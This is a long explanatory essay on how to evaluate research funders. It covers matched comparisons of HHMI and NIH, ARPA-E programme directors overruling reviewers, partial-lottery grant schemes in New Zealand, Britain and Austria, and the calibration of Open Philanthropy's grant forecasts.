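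The real references in the extra papers are a bigger problem for citation counts. The Italian publications from 2010 to 2012 listed 38 references each on average. If arXiv papers are similar, the submissions of September 2026 contained about 1.5 million references, twice as many as those of two years earlier. A paper could collect more citations than an older one without being any more important. Bibliometricians already divide each count by the average for the same field and year, which corrects for this if the extra citations are spread evenly, but not if AI-written papers mostly cite well-known work or cluster in a few topics.

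A funder also can't simply recalculate the link between early and late citations, because measuring how two-year citations predict ten-year citations requires papers that are at least ten years old. In 2026, that means papers from 2016 or earlier, which people wrote and initially cited without language models.

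## Comparing funding models: HHMI, DARPA-style agencies and conventional grants

To find out whether one funding model works better than another, an evaluator has to estimate what the same scientists would have done under the other. Even a perfect measure of a paper's value wouldn't show how much the funder contributed, because good scientists tend to do good work whoever funds them.

Most public agencies fund projects. A scientist proposes one, outside experts score it, and the agency usually pays for the proposals with the best scores. Some funders back people instead, supporting a scientist for several years and letting them choose what to work on. Agencies modelled on America's DARPA hire technical experts for a few years and let each pick projects, even ones that reviewers dislike.

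### How a matched comparison works

Few funded scientists have an exact match among the unfunded, so economists often use propensity weighting to compare the two groups. They estimate each scientist's chance of winning the award from facts such as age, past papers and past funding, and give more weight to non-winners who had a higher estimated chance. In one common version, a non-winner with an estimated chance p gets a weight of p / (1 − p), so someone with a 50% chance counts as one person and someone with a 10% chance counts as a ninth of a person.

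The second method, difference-in-differences, removes any gap that existed before the award. Suppose winners go from two top papers a year to five, while the comparison group goes from one to two. Looking only at the later years would credit the award with three papers. The method compares the growth instead:

(5 − 2) − (2 − 1) = 2

This is right if both groups would have grown by the same amount without the award. Neither method can correct for something the funder saw and the evaluator didn't, such as how a candidate came across in an interview.

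### More hits and more flops

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American charity, supports elite biomedical scientists. They must spend three-quarters of their time on research, and their first review is fairly lenient. HHMI renews more than 80% of them, and the median investigator keeps the funding for 16 years. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, mostly funds specific projects and is less forgiving when they fail.

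Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. They estimated that an HHMI appointment led a scientist to publish 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also estimated a 35% increase in flops, defined as papers that were cited less, allowing for their age, than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment.

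Azoulay and colleagues found that HHMI investigators had both more hits and more flops. They took this as a sign that freedom and security had made the investigators more adventurous, since scientists who take bigger risks should have more of both, whereas merely picking better scientists would be expected to produce more hits and fewer flops. Other measures supported this interpretation. After their appointment, the investigators were more likely to change the keywords that described their work, and a wider range of journals cited them.

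The evidence for risk-taking is weaker than it looks, because the investigators also published more. If they had written 39% more papers of exactly the same mix, they would have had 39% more hits and 39% more flops. Dividing by the growth in papers gives

hits per paper: 1.96 / 1.39 = 1.41
flops per paper: 1.35 / 1.39 = 0.97

The share of papers that were hits rose by about 41%, while the share that flopped hardly changed. This is a little surprising, because if HHMI had only picked better scientists, their share of flops should have fallen. But it doesn't show that people failed more often. According to the science blog Nintil, which has examined the study closely, the investigators' keywords were newer by only about 0.027 years, or ten days.

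### Were the two groups alike?

By Nintil's count, HHMI investigators already had 2.3 times as many top-1% papers before their award, on average, as the prizewinners they were compared with. The most successful investigator had 2.7 times as many as the most successful prizewinner. Weighting the prizewinners differently can't fully correct for this gap, because none of them had a record comparable to the top investigator's. By the end of their careers, the leading investigator had 144 top-1% papers and the leading prizewinner had 38, even though there were more than five prizewinners for every investigator.

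Where the records did match, the scientists may still have differed. Suppose that every HHMI investigator's true rate is two top papers a year and every prizewinner's is one. A few prizewinners happen to publish two in the year before the comparison begins, so the evaluator gives them most of the weight. The next year, the investigators publish two again and the lucky prizewinners fall back to one. Difference-in-differences gives

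(2 − 2) − (1 − 2) = 1

and the award seems to be worth one top paper a year even though it did nothing. Nintil compares this to choosing fund managers by their recent returns, which mixes the skilled with the lucky. The prizewinners' output of top papers did in fact decline, and the study doesn't explain why.

Azoulay and colleagues did a good deal to reduce this problem. They asked HHMI's administrators what the selectors looked for and included those criteria in their estimate of each scientist's chances of selection. One criterion was a major paper without the scientist's former mentor as a coauthor. They found that the two groups were well matched beforehand in the novelty of their topics and the breadth of their citations. They also argued that adventurous scientists couldn't have put themselves forward, since universities made the nominations. (Nintil replies that universities know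 what HHMI likes.) But they conceded that they couldn't rule out the possibility that the judges were good at spotting people who were about to do great things.

The study's model explained only 16% of the variation in who was selected. If the rest was luck, the comparison is more reliable, because luck would make winners and losers more alike. The comparison is biased if the judges' personal impressions of the candidates explain the rest. HHMI interviews its candidates, so such impressions probably played a large part.

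The size of the effect also depends on the method. The 96% comes from a version of the analysis that Azoulay and colleagues admit is more easily biased by trends that began before the award. Their simpler difference-in-differences estimate was 43%. The lower figure seems a better starting point for a funder, though the true effect could easily be smaller still.

The NIH side of the comparison is dated too. Azoulay and colleagues described the typical NIH project grant as lasting three years, based on grants from 1960 to 2002. Nintil found that fewer than 10% of NIH project grants now run for three years or less, and that five years is normal. HHMI investigators also got more money, more time for research and a prestigious title. Even a flawless comparison would measure the combined effect of all these differences, so a foundation that copied only the longer grants couldn't expect the same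 result.

Reformers have still used the study. *‘Science by consensus’ impedes scientific creativity and progress* cites it in support of a plan to fund a much broader group of scientists. HHMI had about 250 investigators when Nintil was writing, and Azoulay himself has said it's unclear how far the model would scale.

### Better comparisons, and what they cost

*The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* found that NIH-funded laboratories with more money had more influential top papers. This held for money that arrived after a paper came out as well as money that arrived before. A grant can't improve a paper already in print, so at least part of the link must come from success attracting funding.

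NIH has also tried funding people, through its Director's Pioneer Award, which pays about $700,000 a year for five years. An evaluation of 35 awards from 2004 to 2006, which Nintil reviews, had a better comparison group than the HHMI study because it included finalists who did not win. It also used 94 experts' ratings of 1,923 papers instead of relying on citations alone. Pioneers and HHMI investigators ranked about equal, followed by the finalists, then NIH grantees with similar records, then NIH grantees chosen at random.

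Even the finalists weren't fully comparable to the winners. They had slightly fewer citations beforehand, and the judges turned down some excellent applicants because they expected other funders to pay for the work. An earlier report on the programme found that 80% of unsuccessful applicants went on to do at least part of what they had proposed, and 24% did all of it. So for most applicants, the alternative to the award was doing the work later or on a smaller scale, with other funding.

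The ranking also changes when cost is taken into account. The Pioneers published fewer than 300 papers. Randomly chosen NIH grants with the same total cost would have produced about twice as many papers, and usually more total citations. The Pioneers' best papers were cited more than the best papers from the random grants, but the evaluation didn't include the cost per highly cited paper, which a funder looking for breakthroughs would most want to know. *Big Science vs. Little Science* made that comparison for ordinary grants and found that two small grants yielded 20% more high-impact articles than one large one.

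Changing the measure can reverse the result. *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants* compared 1,594 grants to NIH's own staff scientists, who don't have to apply for outside money, with 97,054 grants to outside researchers between 2009 and 2019. The outside grants produced more papers and citations per dollar, but those papers often had other funding as well, so their cost to NIH understates their full cost. The in-house grants produced more research that influenced later clinical work.

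### DARPA's famous successes

DARPA's supporters often justify its budget by pointing to the internet and GPS, which both grew out of research it supported in its early years. Governments have set up new agencies on the same model. But DARPA has no comparison group. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) notes that most research on the agency is qualitative and treats its managers' freedom to choose projects as one part of a larger way of working.

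The famous cases are some evidence in DARPA's favor. If payoffs have heavy tails, two successes of this size could repay everything DARPA has ever spent, even if its support only brought them forward by a few years. But people chose these cases because they succeeded, as with the tracing studies, so they don't show how often the agency's projects succeed. A list of failures, such as the bankrupt computer maker Thinking Machines, wouldn't show that either.

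A complete list of DARPA's projects would give its success rate, but wouldn't show whether its managers' freedom caused it. DARPA's wealthy military customer could also have contributed, as could its decision to start work on computer networks when the field was very young. To separate these causes, an evaluator would need to compare similar agencies that chose their projects differently but worked on similar problems at the same time.

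The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a review of DARPA's energy counterpart, reports that Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, told the review committee there are "no viable metrics for judging success" at such agencies. As an example, the committee noted that DARPA had funded alternatives to standard silicon chips for decades before industry took much interest. Reviewers looking at that work after ten years would probably have called it a waste. The lack of metrics is a fair defence against hasty criticism, but it makes praise equally hard to justify, so the case for copying DARPA rests mainly on its reputation.

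### Overruling the reviewers at ARPA-E

ARPA-E, DARPA's energy counterpart, offers better evidence because it asks outside reviewers to score every full proposal and then lets its programme directors ignore the scores. Congress authorised the agency in 2007 and first funded it in 2009. Programme directors serve for about three years, so they have little career reason to choose safe projects.

Goldstein and Kearney obtained the scores for 1,216 proposals submitted up to 2015, of which the agency selected 31%. For each programme, they worked out which projects would have won on scores alone. One battery programme, for example, funded 9 of 74 proposals, so the cut-off was the ninth-highest average score. They called a funded project "promoted" if its average score was below its programme's cut-off.

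Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% were promoted. Random selection would have given about 69%, so the directors agreed with the reviewers to some extent. Among proposals with the same average score, they preferred those on which reviewers disagreed. A high score from one reviewer helped a proposal, and a low score from another did little harm. Proposals that reviewers called "creative" also did better than their scores suggested, though reviewers seldom used the word.

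The promoted projects did about as well as the others on early measures. In the table, "market engagement" means at least one sign of commercial activity, such as private investment, a new company or a product. The last column gives rough 95% ranges calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Result by early 2016 | Share of all projects | Promoted projects compared with the rest (percentage points) | Plausible range |
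|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 | −20 to +25 |
| Market engagement | 32% | +3.1 | −14 to +20 |

Goldstein and Kearney conclude that the directors brought in riskier and more creative ideas without a significant loss of short-term performance. Their estimates are too imprecise to support much confidence that performance didn't suffer. The study might not have detected a drop of 20 percentage points in promoted projects' likelihood of leading to a patent application, which would be almost half the average rate. Projects promoted despite one very low score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to an application, although one or two such results could occur by chance among the 15 that the paper reports.

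Even if the low-scoring proposals that directors chose performed exactly as well as the high-scoring ones, this could be because the directors saw merit that the reviewers missed, or because the scores predict so little that low-scoring proposals picked at random would have done just as well. Goldstein and Kearney found no consistent link between a funded project's scores and its results, which leaves the second explanation open. They also cite two conflicting analyses of the same NIH data. The first found that review scores predicted papers and citations, and the later one found that they did so only for the best-rated grants.

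The missing evidence is what happened to the high-scoring proposals that the directors rejected. Suppose promoted projects and high-scoring funded projects both succeed 30% of the time. If the rejected high-scorers would have succeeded 20% of the time, the directors improved the portfolio. If they would have succeeded 40% of the time, the directors made it worse. Goldstein and Kearney say plainly that they couldn't observe these results. (They also disclose that Kearney is an investor with a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.)

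### Twenty-five startups

*Patenting and Business Outcomes for Cleantech Startups* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 startups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with 1,262 other companies. These included applicants ARPA-E had rejected, companies funded by another Energy Department office, and other clean-energy startups of the same age. After the award, the ARPA-E companies patented at about twice the rate of the others. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, as measured by survival, raising venture capital, and being acquired or going public, but no better than the other clean-energy startups.

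ARPA-E tries to choose the best applicants, so its companies should outperform the rejected ones even if the money doesn't help. Comparing them with startups that never applied avoids this problem but creates another, because those startups may have had safer technology and no need for a government grant. Goldstein told Physics Today (*ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, 2020) that it was important to know that high-risk projects had not done worse than safer ones. That is a reasonable reading of the result if the ARPA-E companies really were riskier.

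With only 25 companies, the study could also have missed a large benefit. If 20% of ordinary startups succeed, ARPA-E's would have to succeed more than 40% of the time before a study this small was likely to show a reliable difference.

People connected with the agency objected that the study left out companies that grew out of university projects, including the battery maker QuantumScape, which was about to go public at an expected value of $3.3 billion. Goldstein replied that counting only companies that already existed when they received the award kept the comparison fair. She was right about the comparison, because the other groups had no equivalent set of later spin-offs. But the objection still matters for judging the agency as a whole, since its largest successes may come from laboratories that hadn't yet started a company when they were funded.

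David Danielson, one of ARPA-E's first programme directors and by then an investor in some of its companies, proposed counting firms worth at least $1 billion. Three of them, including QuantumScape, were together worth $8.5 billion, about two and a half times everything ARPA-E had spent. Danielson likened this to a 19% annual return for taxpayers. The figure leaves out the private money invested in the three companies, and most of their value belongs to shareholders. It is also valid only if the companies would have been worth nothing without ARPA-E. Danielson is right that a few large successes may matter more than the average startup, but he is making the same argument that others make from the internet and GPS, and adding a rate of return.

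Norm Augustine, who chaired the committee whose report recommended creating ARPA-E, put little weight on patent counts. He told Physics Today that some organisations file four or five patents where one would do, to impress a funder or a boss. He thought the ideal measure would be the carbon emissions ARPA-E had prevented, but that this was probably impossible to calculate.

### Britain's ARIA and the next round of studies

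Britain's version of DARPA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is too young for any of these comparisons, and politicians have so far mostly questioned it about other things. In September 2026, members of the House of Lords pressed its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, about its partnerships with American firms. *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that she said the benefits outweighed the risks and that keeping science companies in Britain was "not only Aria's responsibility". Whether companies stay in Britain is a separate question from whether ARIA chose the right research, though it is easier to observe.

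A minister told the Lords in 2025 that ARIA publishes the recipients of its programme funding and that the national auditor checks its accounts every year (Westminster Brief, *ARIA*). The agency is exempt from the general freedom of information law. To make a matched comparison, an evaluator needs both the list of recipients and a record of who else applied, what reviewers thought of them and what they did next.

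UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, is paying for studies of this kind. *Metascience Unit research grants successful applicants* (2025) lists a project led by Ohid Yaqub on whether funders should back people or projects. Another project, listed in *Data for Metascience successful research projects* (2025), will follow funded and unfunded applicants and try to estimate the return on fellowships. It will have to separate the effect of a fellowship from the effect of later funding. *Largest study of its kind*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), found that people who win funding early are more likely to win it again, across several funders and countries. A fellow's success ten years later may therefore owe much to other grants that the fellowship helped to attract.

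ARIA could make a better study possible at little cost by collecting outside scores for every serious proposal, as ARPA-E did, and keeping in touch with the high-scoring applicants it rejected. Evaluators could then compare the projects its programme directors chose with those they rejected.

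## Funding by lottery as a way to learn what grants do

Comparing funded applicants with rejected ones is misleading to the extent that reviewers pick the better applicants. If reviewers can't tell which of the good proposals are better, a funder loses little by drawing lots among them, and the applicants who lose the draw make an excellent comparison group. Two teams used the same American data to study how well reviewers rank proposals and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

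### Can reviewers tell good proposals apart?

NIH committees give each application a percentile score, ranking it against the others they reviewed that year. Lower scores are better. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reprints, with notes, a 2015 study by the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha of 137,215 project grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants that the same committee reviewed in the same year and whose applicants had similar records. A score about 10 points worse went with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer papers in the most-cited 1%. The reviewers apparently saw something in the proposals that wasn't in the applicants' CVs.

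Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, since NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this range, scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in citations. If one grant were picked at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations. The team suggested that reviewers could identify the top 20% of applications and select among them by lottery.

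Both teams can be right. In the reanalysis, each one-point improvement in score was still associated with 9.6 more citations, so a grant scored 5 would collect 96 more citations on average than one scored 15, a large difference given that the average grant in the larger sample collected 291. But individual totals vary so widely (their standard deviation is 574) that the scores are nearly useless for predicting which of two good projects will do better. They may still be quite useful to an agency that funds thousands. Part of that difference may also be an artefact. Fang and colleagues point out that recent grants tended to have both better scores and more citations per paper, and they couldn't adjust for the year of the award. Li and Agha did adjust for it, but over a wider range of scores.

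Ranking proposals may be getting harder. Bulla and Mikula report that in the latest round of a large European Union fellowship scheme, only about 5% of proposals fell below the quality threshold, compared with about 20% in previous years. They link the change to applicants' use of language models, which fits the timing but isn't proven by it. Whatever the cause, when nearly every proposal scores well, tiny differences in score decide who gets funded.

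### How a partial lottery works

Under partial randomisation, reviewers decide which proposals deserve funding and chance decides which of those receive it. The Health Research Council of New Zealand became the first major government funder to do this in 2013, with its Explorer Grants for unconventional health research. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, describe the procedure:

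1. Researchers submit a six-page proposal for a fixed sum of NZ$150,000 (about US$100,000) over up to two years. The panel doesn't see their names.
2. Three panel members each vote yes or no on whether the idea could transform its field and whether it is workable.
3. Every proposal with at least two yes votes enters the pool. The panel does not rank them.
4. Staff give each proposal in the pool a random number in a spreadsheet and fund them from the smallest number upwards until the budget runs out.

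A random number has nothing to do with an applicant's talent, ambition or connections, so winners and losers differ in these only by luck. Suppose that 40 of 100 applicants in a pool are exceptional and 50 of the 100 win. On average 20 of the winners will be exceptional, and the number will usually fall between 15 and 25. The same goes for traits that nobody recorded, such as the personal impressions that made HHMI's investigators so hard to match. Luck can still produce lopsided groups when the pool is small, but in a large pool

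average result of winners − average result of losers ≈ average effect of winning on the people in the pool

The evaluator has to compare people from the same draw, because the odds change from year to year. In New Zealand, 3 of 17 fundable proposals won in 2013 and 15 of 24 in 2019. Almost half of the losers applied in 2013, while most of the winners applied later and had less time to publish, so pooling the years would make the comparison unfair. In 2016 and 2018 there was enough money to fund the whole pool, so those years had no losers and add nothing to the comparison.

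The evaluator also has to follow everyone who loses the lottery, including those who stop applying for grants. RoRI found that early winners went on to win more grants largely because they applied more often, not because reviewers favoured them. An evaluator who followed only people who applied again would miss that effect.

### New Zealand's result

Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) used the Explorer Grants as a randomised trial in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*. They followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years and divided the winners' rate of output by the losers', so a rate ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio was 0.95 for publications, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) of 0.67 to 1.39. For citations it was 1.06, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.43.

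If the losers published ten papers each, the best estimate for the winners is 9.5, but anything from 6.7 to 13.9 is plausible. The top of that range is a 39% gain, the same as Azoulay and colleagues' estimate for HHMI's far more generous awards. The bottom is a loss of a third, which might mean that the grants drew people away from more productive work. Philip Clarke, one of the investigators, told HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, that the results were "inconclusive" and that the study was a proof of concept. That seems right, and it would be a mistake to cite this trial as evidence that grants don't work.

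A small grant probably has a small effect. Someone who publishes four papers a year will publish about 15 in 3.8 years, so one extra paper would be a gain of about 7%. The width of the publication interval gives a rough idea of how many researchers a trial would need to detect a gain of that size. It implies a standard error of about 0.186 on a logarithmic scale, and the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of people. For a 90% chance of detecting a true rate ratio R,

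n ≈ 88 × (3.24 × 0.186 / ln R)²

where 3.24 combines the usual 5% significance level with 90% power.

| True gain in publications | Researchers needed | Years at New Zealand's 2019 rate (24 in the pool) |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | about 300 | 12 |
| 20% | about 960 | 40 |
| 7% | about 7,000 | 290 |

These figures assume the same spread of output, length of follow-up and mix of winners and losers as in the original trial. But they show that 88 people were too few to reliably detect even the largest gain in the table.

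Publications may also be the wrong outcome to measure. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026) compared British award winners with similar unsuccessful candidates, using matching instead of a lottery. It found no detectable effect on publications or citations but a large one on later research income. If early grants mainly increase later research income, future lottery trials should measure it as well as publications.

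### Would a lottery choose better projects than a committee?

In *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) worked out what it would take to test whether a lottery picks a better set of projects than a committee does. Their hypothetical trial assigns fundable applications at random to one method or the other, then compares the funded projects. Since both groups of projects receive money, the trial doesn't test the effect of funding itself.

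They assumed that a difference of 0.4 standard deviations in benefit to patients would be worth detecting. Detecting it with 90% power would take 132 funded projects in each group. If one application in five succeeds, the funder needs 1,320 applications. A large British health funder that could enter 180 a year would need 7.3 years to collect them. Research and approval would take about another ten years, so the result would be available in year 17.

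Even this is probably optimistic, because 0.4 standard deviations is a big difference. In Fang and colleagues' data, scores and citations had a correlation of about 0.09. If a committee's scores were no more accurate than that, funding the best-scored fifth of a pool would beat a lottery by about 0.12 standard deviations (0.09 × 1.4, since the top fifth of a bell curve averages 1.4 standard deviations above the mean). Detecting a gap that small would take roughly ten times as many applications, which would take more than 70 years to collect. By NIH's figures, though, the gap would amount to about 70 citations per grant, around a quarter of the average. A funder that replaced its committee with a lottery could therefore lose something worthwhile without ever finding out.

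Several funders working together could collect applications faster. Running the trial might cost only about £1 million, since the funders would award the grants anyway. Small pilots won't replace such a trial. *Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025) describes a pilot at the University of Leeds in which 26 projects applied, six entered the draw and one won. The interviews with participants were informative, but one winner is too few to estimate the effect of funding.

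### The British Academy's larger pool

The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has used a lottery for its Small Research Grants since 2022. According to the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications have risen by about 70%, to more than 1,100 in the latest round. About 60% pass the quality threshold, so roughly 660 people enter each draw. If their output varied as much as that of New Zealand's health researchers, two rounds would be enough to detect a 20% gain, and about 11 to detect a 7% gain. The grants last up to two years, so the academy has extended the trial to 2028 to give results time to appear.

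So far the findings are about who applies and who wins.

| Researchers' background | Share of applications, before and after | Share of awards, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% → 19% | 11% → 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% → 4% | 2% → 3% |

The share of awards going to Asian and Asian British researchers rose by six points, and so did their share of applications. Most of the change therefore came before the draw, not from the draw removing reviewers' bias. Their share of awards is still slightly lower than their share of applications. A fair draw could cause that gap only by chance, so if it persists, the academy should look at its quality threshold.

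Applications might have grown for other reasons. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the scheme with two of the academy's fellowships, before and after the switch. They estimate that the lottery attracted about 500 extra applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. This is good evidence that announcing a lottery changes who applies. An effect of funding measured in the new applicant pool therefore might not have held in the old one.

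### Austria's 1000 Ideas

The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) uses a lottery in 1000 Ideas, a programme for risky research that offers up to about €175,000 for two years. Board members screen anonymous proposals, and an international jury picks the fundable ones and recommends some of them for immediate funding. The board then draws a similar number of winners from the rest of the fundable proposals, using sealed letters. Winners never learn whether they were chosen by the jury or by lot. By 2025 the programme had received 1,135 applications and made 107 grants.

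Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*, found that citations varied more among its projects than among FWF's conventional grants (a standard deviation of 3.01 against 2.45, after adjustment), which they take as a sign of greater risk-taking. But the programme also differs from conventional grants in size, anonymity and the kind of idea it asks for, so we can't attribute the difference to the lottery. Funding may not be the cause either, because unfunded applicants to 1000 Ideas had a standard deviation of 2.97, almost as high as that of the funded ones. The evaluators discount this because unfunded applicants to the two programmes did not differ significantly. But the gap between those groups was nearly as large as the gap between the funded groups, and the simplest explanation is that more adventurous people apply to 1000 Ideas.

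*Funding high-risk research* (Vingre) gives the lead evaluator's estimate that around a quarter of awardees missed their original aims. In the evaluation, 21% of the 56 respondents said they had missed them, but another 45% said their projects were still running. Among those who gave a definite answer, nearly 40% reported a failure. The survey didn't include this question for conventional grantees, so nobody can say whether that rate is high.

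The evaluation also found that under the lottery, applicants' past citations had less influence on who got funded and the novelty of their work had more. The first result is expected, because a lottery is designed to work that way. The second is odd, because a fair draw gives novel proposals no advantage. Either the jury had already let more of them into the pool, or the pool was so small that more of them were drawn by chance. The evaluators warn that few applications reached the draw and that their estimates are only indicative.

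### What the draw leaves out

A lottery measures what money does for applicants whom reviewers have already shortlisted. New Zealand's panels turned down 308 of 394 proposals between 2013 and 2019, and the trial can't show whether any of those rejections was right, or whether health research was the best use of the money. A funder could draw lots among groups campaigning for tighter AI regulation and learn whether grants help them get laws passed, but not whether the laws make anyone safer.

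Comparing winners with losers can't detect effects that a grant scheme has on both groups equally. A study of a Swiss programme, described in Social Science Space's *simply applying for a competitive grant is a win* (2018), found that preparing a proposal raised researchers' output whether or not they won. If so, a trial that compares only people who applied would miss part of the competition's benefit.

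To test the reviewers' judgment, a funder has to pay for some proposals that the reviewers didn't like. Suppose it has 200 proposals and money for 50. It could fund the 35 with the best scores and draw the other 15 at random from the remaining 165. Since both groups have grants, a later difference between them would reflect the quality of the proposals and the people behind them. The staff who support and assess the projects shouldn't know which ones were drawn at random, or they might give up on those too early. With only 15 such projects a year, evidence would build up slowly, and the earlier arithmetic on sample size still applies, but the funder would see some results that an ordinary competition never produces.

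The same draw could test whether officials choose well when they overrule reviewers. About 1% of the grants that Li and Agha studied had scores worse than 50, and among these, grants with worse scores tended to have more citations. They infer that officials had spotted proposals the reviewers underrated. Low scores may also mean very little, as with ARPA-E's low-scored projects. If the officials' choices do better than proposals with equally bad scores funded at random, the officials' judgment explains the difference.

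A gentler version gives every proposal some chance of funding but gives stronger ones better odds. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados (2026), in *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty*, propose a weighted lottery of this kind, partly because funding purely on expected impact would concentrate the money on a few top researchers. A weighted lottery would also let an evaluator estimate what the whole pool would have produced if all of it had been funded. The evaluator would count a funded project that had a 10% chance as ten projects, and one that had a 50% chance as two. Unlike the economists who studied HHMI, the evaluator would know each applicant's chances exactly.

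A funder can learn what kinds of applicants would win a lottery without running a real one. Stafford and colleagues suggest letting the committee decide as usual while a computer draws imaginary winners from the same pool thousands of times. Comparing the two would show cheaply whether the committee favours famous universities, though not what the imaginary winners would have discovered.

### Is it fair, and does it lower standards?

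Many researchers dislike the idea of a lottery, particularly those whose applications were turned down. In the New Zealand survey, 63% of the applicants who replied accepted a lottery for Explorer Grants and 25% did not. Acceptance was 78% among winners and 44% among people the panel had turned down. Only five people who had lost the draw replied. Just 40% of respondents would accept a lottery for other kinds of grant. One respondent asked why the funder didn't just use the rank.

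The usual reply is that ranking already involves a good deal of luck, since different reviewers might have chosen differently, and that a lottery merely makes this luck explicit. Vingre reports that many of the Austrian interviewees spoke of "hidden randomness" in ordinary competitions. The argument is convincing for proposals that reviewers can barely separate, but less so for the best ones, because Li and Agha found that scores were most informative at the very top. Ten of the New Zealand respondents suggested funding the outstanding proposals directly and drawing lots among the rest, much as Austria does. That seems a sensible compromise, though it leaves the funder with no comparison group for its best applicants.

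The worry about quality is harder to dismiss. About half of the Austrian applicants surveyed, funded and unfunded, thought that a lottery increased the risk of funding poor projects. The threshold keeps out proposals that reviewers consider unsound, but if scores carry even a little information, a lottery among the remaining proposals gives some of it up. A funder should accept that loss as part of the experiment only if somebody tracks what happens to the applicants who lose the draw. Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues similarly say in *Research funder's handbook* that trying something new isn't an experiment unless the funder has also arranged to learn from it.

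Lotteries are also supposed to save time. In New Zealand, 75% of respondents said the draw made no difference to how long they spent on their proposals, presumably because they still had to convince the panel. Holding the draw before applicants write full proposals saves much more time. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied a German fund for university teaching that drew 500 of 5,792 short outlines and asked only those applicants for full proposals. They estimate that this process cost €4.2 million in working time, compared with €13.1 million if everyone willing to write a full proposal had done so. Only a quarter of applicants expected the process to produce better projects than conventional review, but the reviewers found the proposals about as good as they had expected.

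## Funders reviewing their own grants: predictions and lookbacks

A lottery needs hundreds of applicants to detect a modest effect, but any funder can write down what it expects from a grant and later check whether that happened. These checks don't compare funded grants with rejected ones, but they produce many small results, and the written forecasts keep the funder from misremembering what it expected.

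### Open Philanthropy's 2,850 predictions

*Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes the forecasts that Open Philanthropy and GiveWell had recently started making about their grants. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that directs money mostly to health programmes in poor countries. At first Open Philanthropy put little effort into making sure anyone could measure the results.

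Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reported that 1,345 were ready to be scored and that staff had marked 743 of those true or false. In one prediction, staff gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have employees in at least two European countries besides Britain by January 2018. In another, they gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant.

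| Stated probability | Predictions scored | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 86 | 17% |
| 20–40% | 133 | 33% |
| 40–60% | 251 | 53% |
| 60–80% | 224 | 67% |
| 80–100% | 49 | 80% |

Staff were well calibrated except on the eight predictions they made with more than 90% confidence, of which only five came true.

The average Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.250 for answering 50% every time. To show where the score came from, Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, split it into three parts:

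Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base uncertainty

0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

Base uncertainty measures how hard the questions would be for someone who knew only how often such predictions come true. If b is that overall rate, base uncertainty is b × (1 − b). Here 382 of the 743 predictions came true, so b is 0.514 and base uncertainty rounds to the maximum of 0.250.

Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. Prieto sorted the predictions into ten bands by stated probability and took the squared gap between each band's success rate and the overall rate. In the lowest band, 5 of 44 predictions (11%) came true. That is 40 points below the overall rate, so the squared gap is 0.16. The average over all 743 predictions is 0.037. Perfect foresight would have scored 0.250, so the forecasts removed about 15% of the uncertainty.

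Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the probabilities people forecast and how often the predicted events happened. In the lowest band, the average forecast was 6% and 11% of the predictions came true, a squared gap of about 0.003. Overall miscalibration was 0.004, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 6 percentage points.

Perfect calibration would therefore have improved the score only from 0.217 to 0.213. Nearly all the room for improvement is in resolution, and a third of the predictions were between 40% and 60%, where a forecaster commits to very little. Staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. Prieto passes on Muehlhauser's explanation that people can learn calibration by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but have to research each question to improve resolution. Prieto wasn't sure the extra research would be worth the time.

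### What the score leaves out

Investigators usually scored their own predictions because they knew the grantees. They could unintentionally choose easy questions or score ambiguous results in their own favor. Staff had also not marked 602 of the 1,345 predictions true or false, mostly because the grants had not yet come up for renewal. Others were too vague or too much trouble to check. If those 602 would have had an average score of 0.29, the full record would be no better than answering 50% every time. There is no particular reason to expect an average that bad, but the actual figure is unknown.

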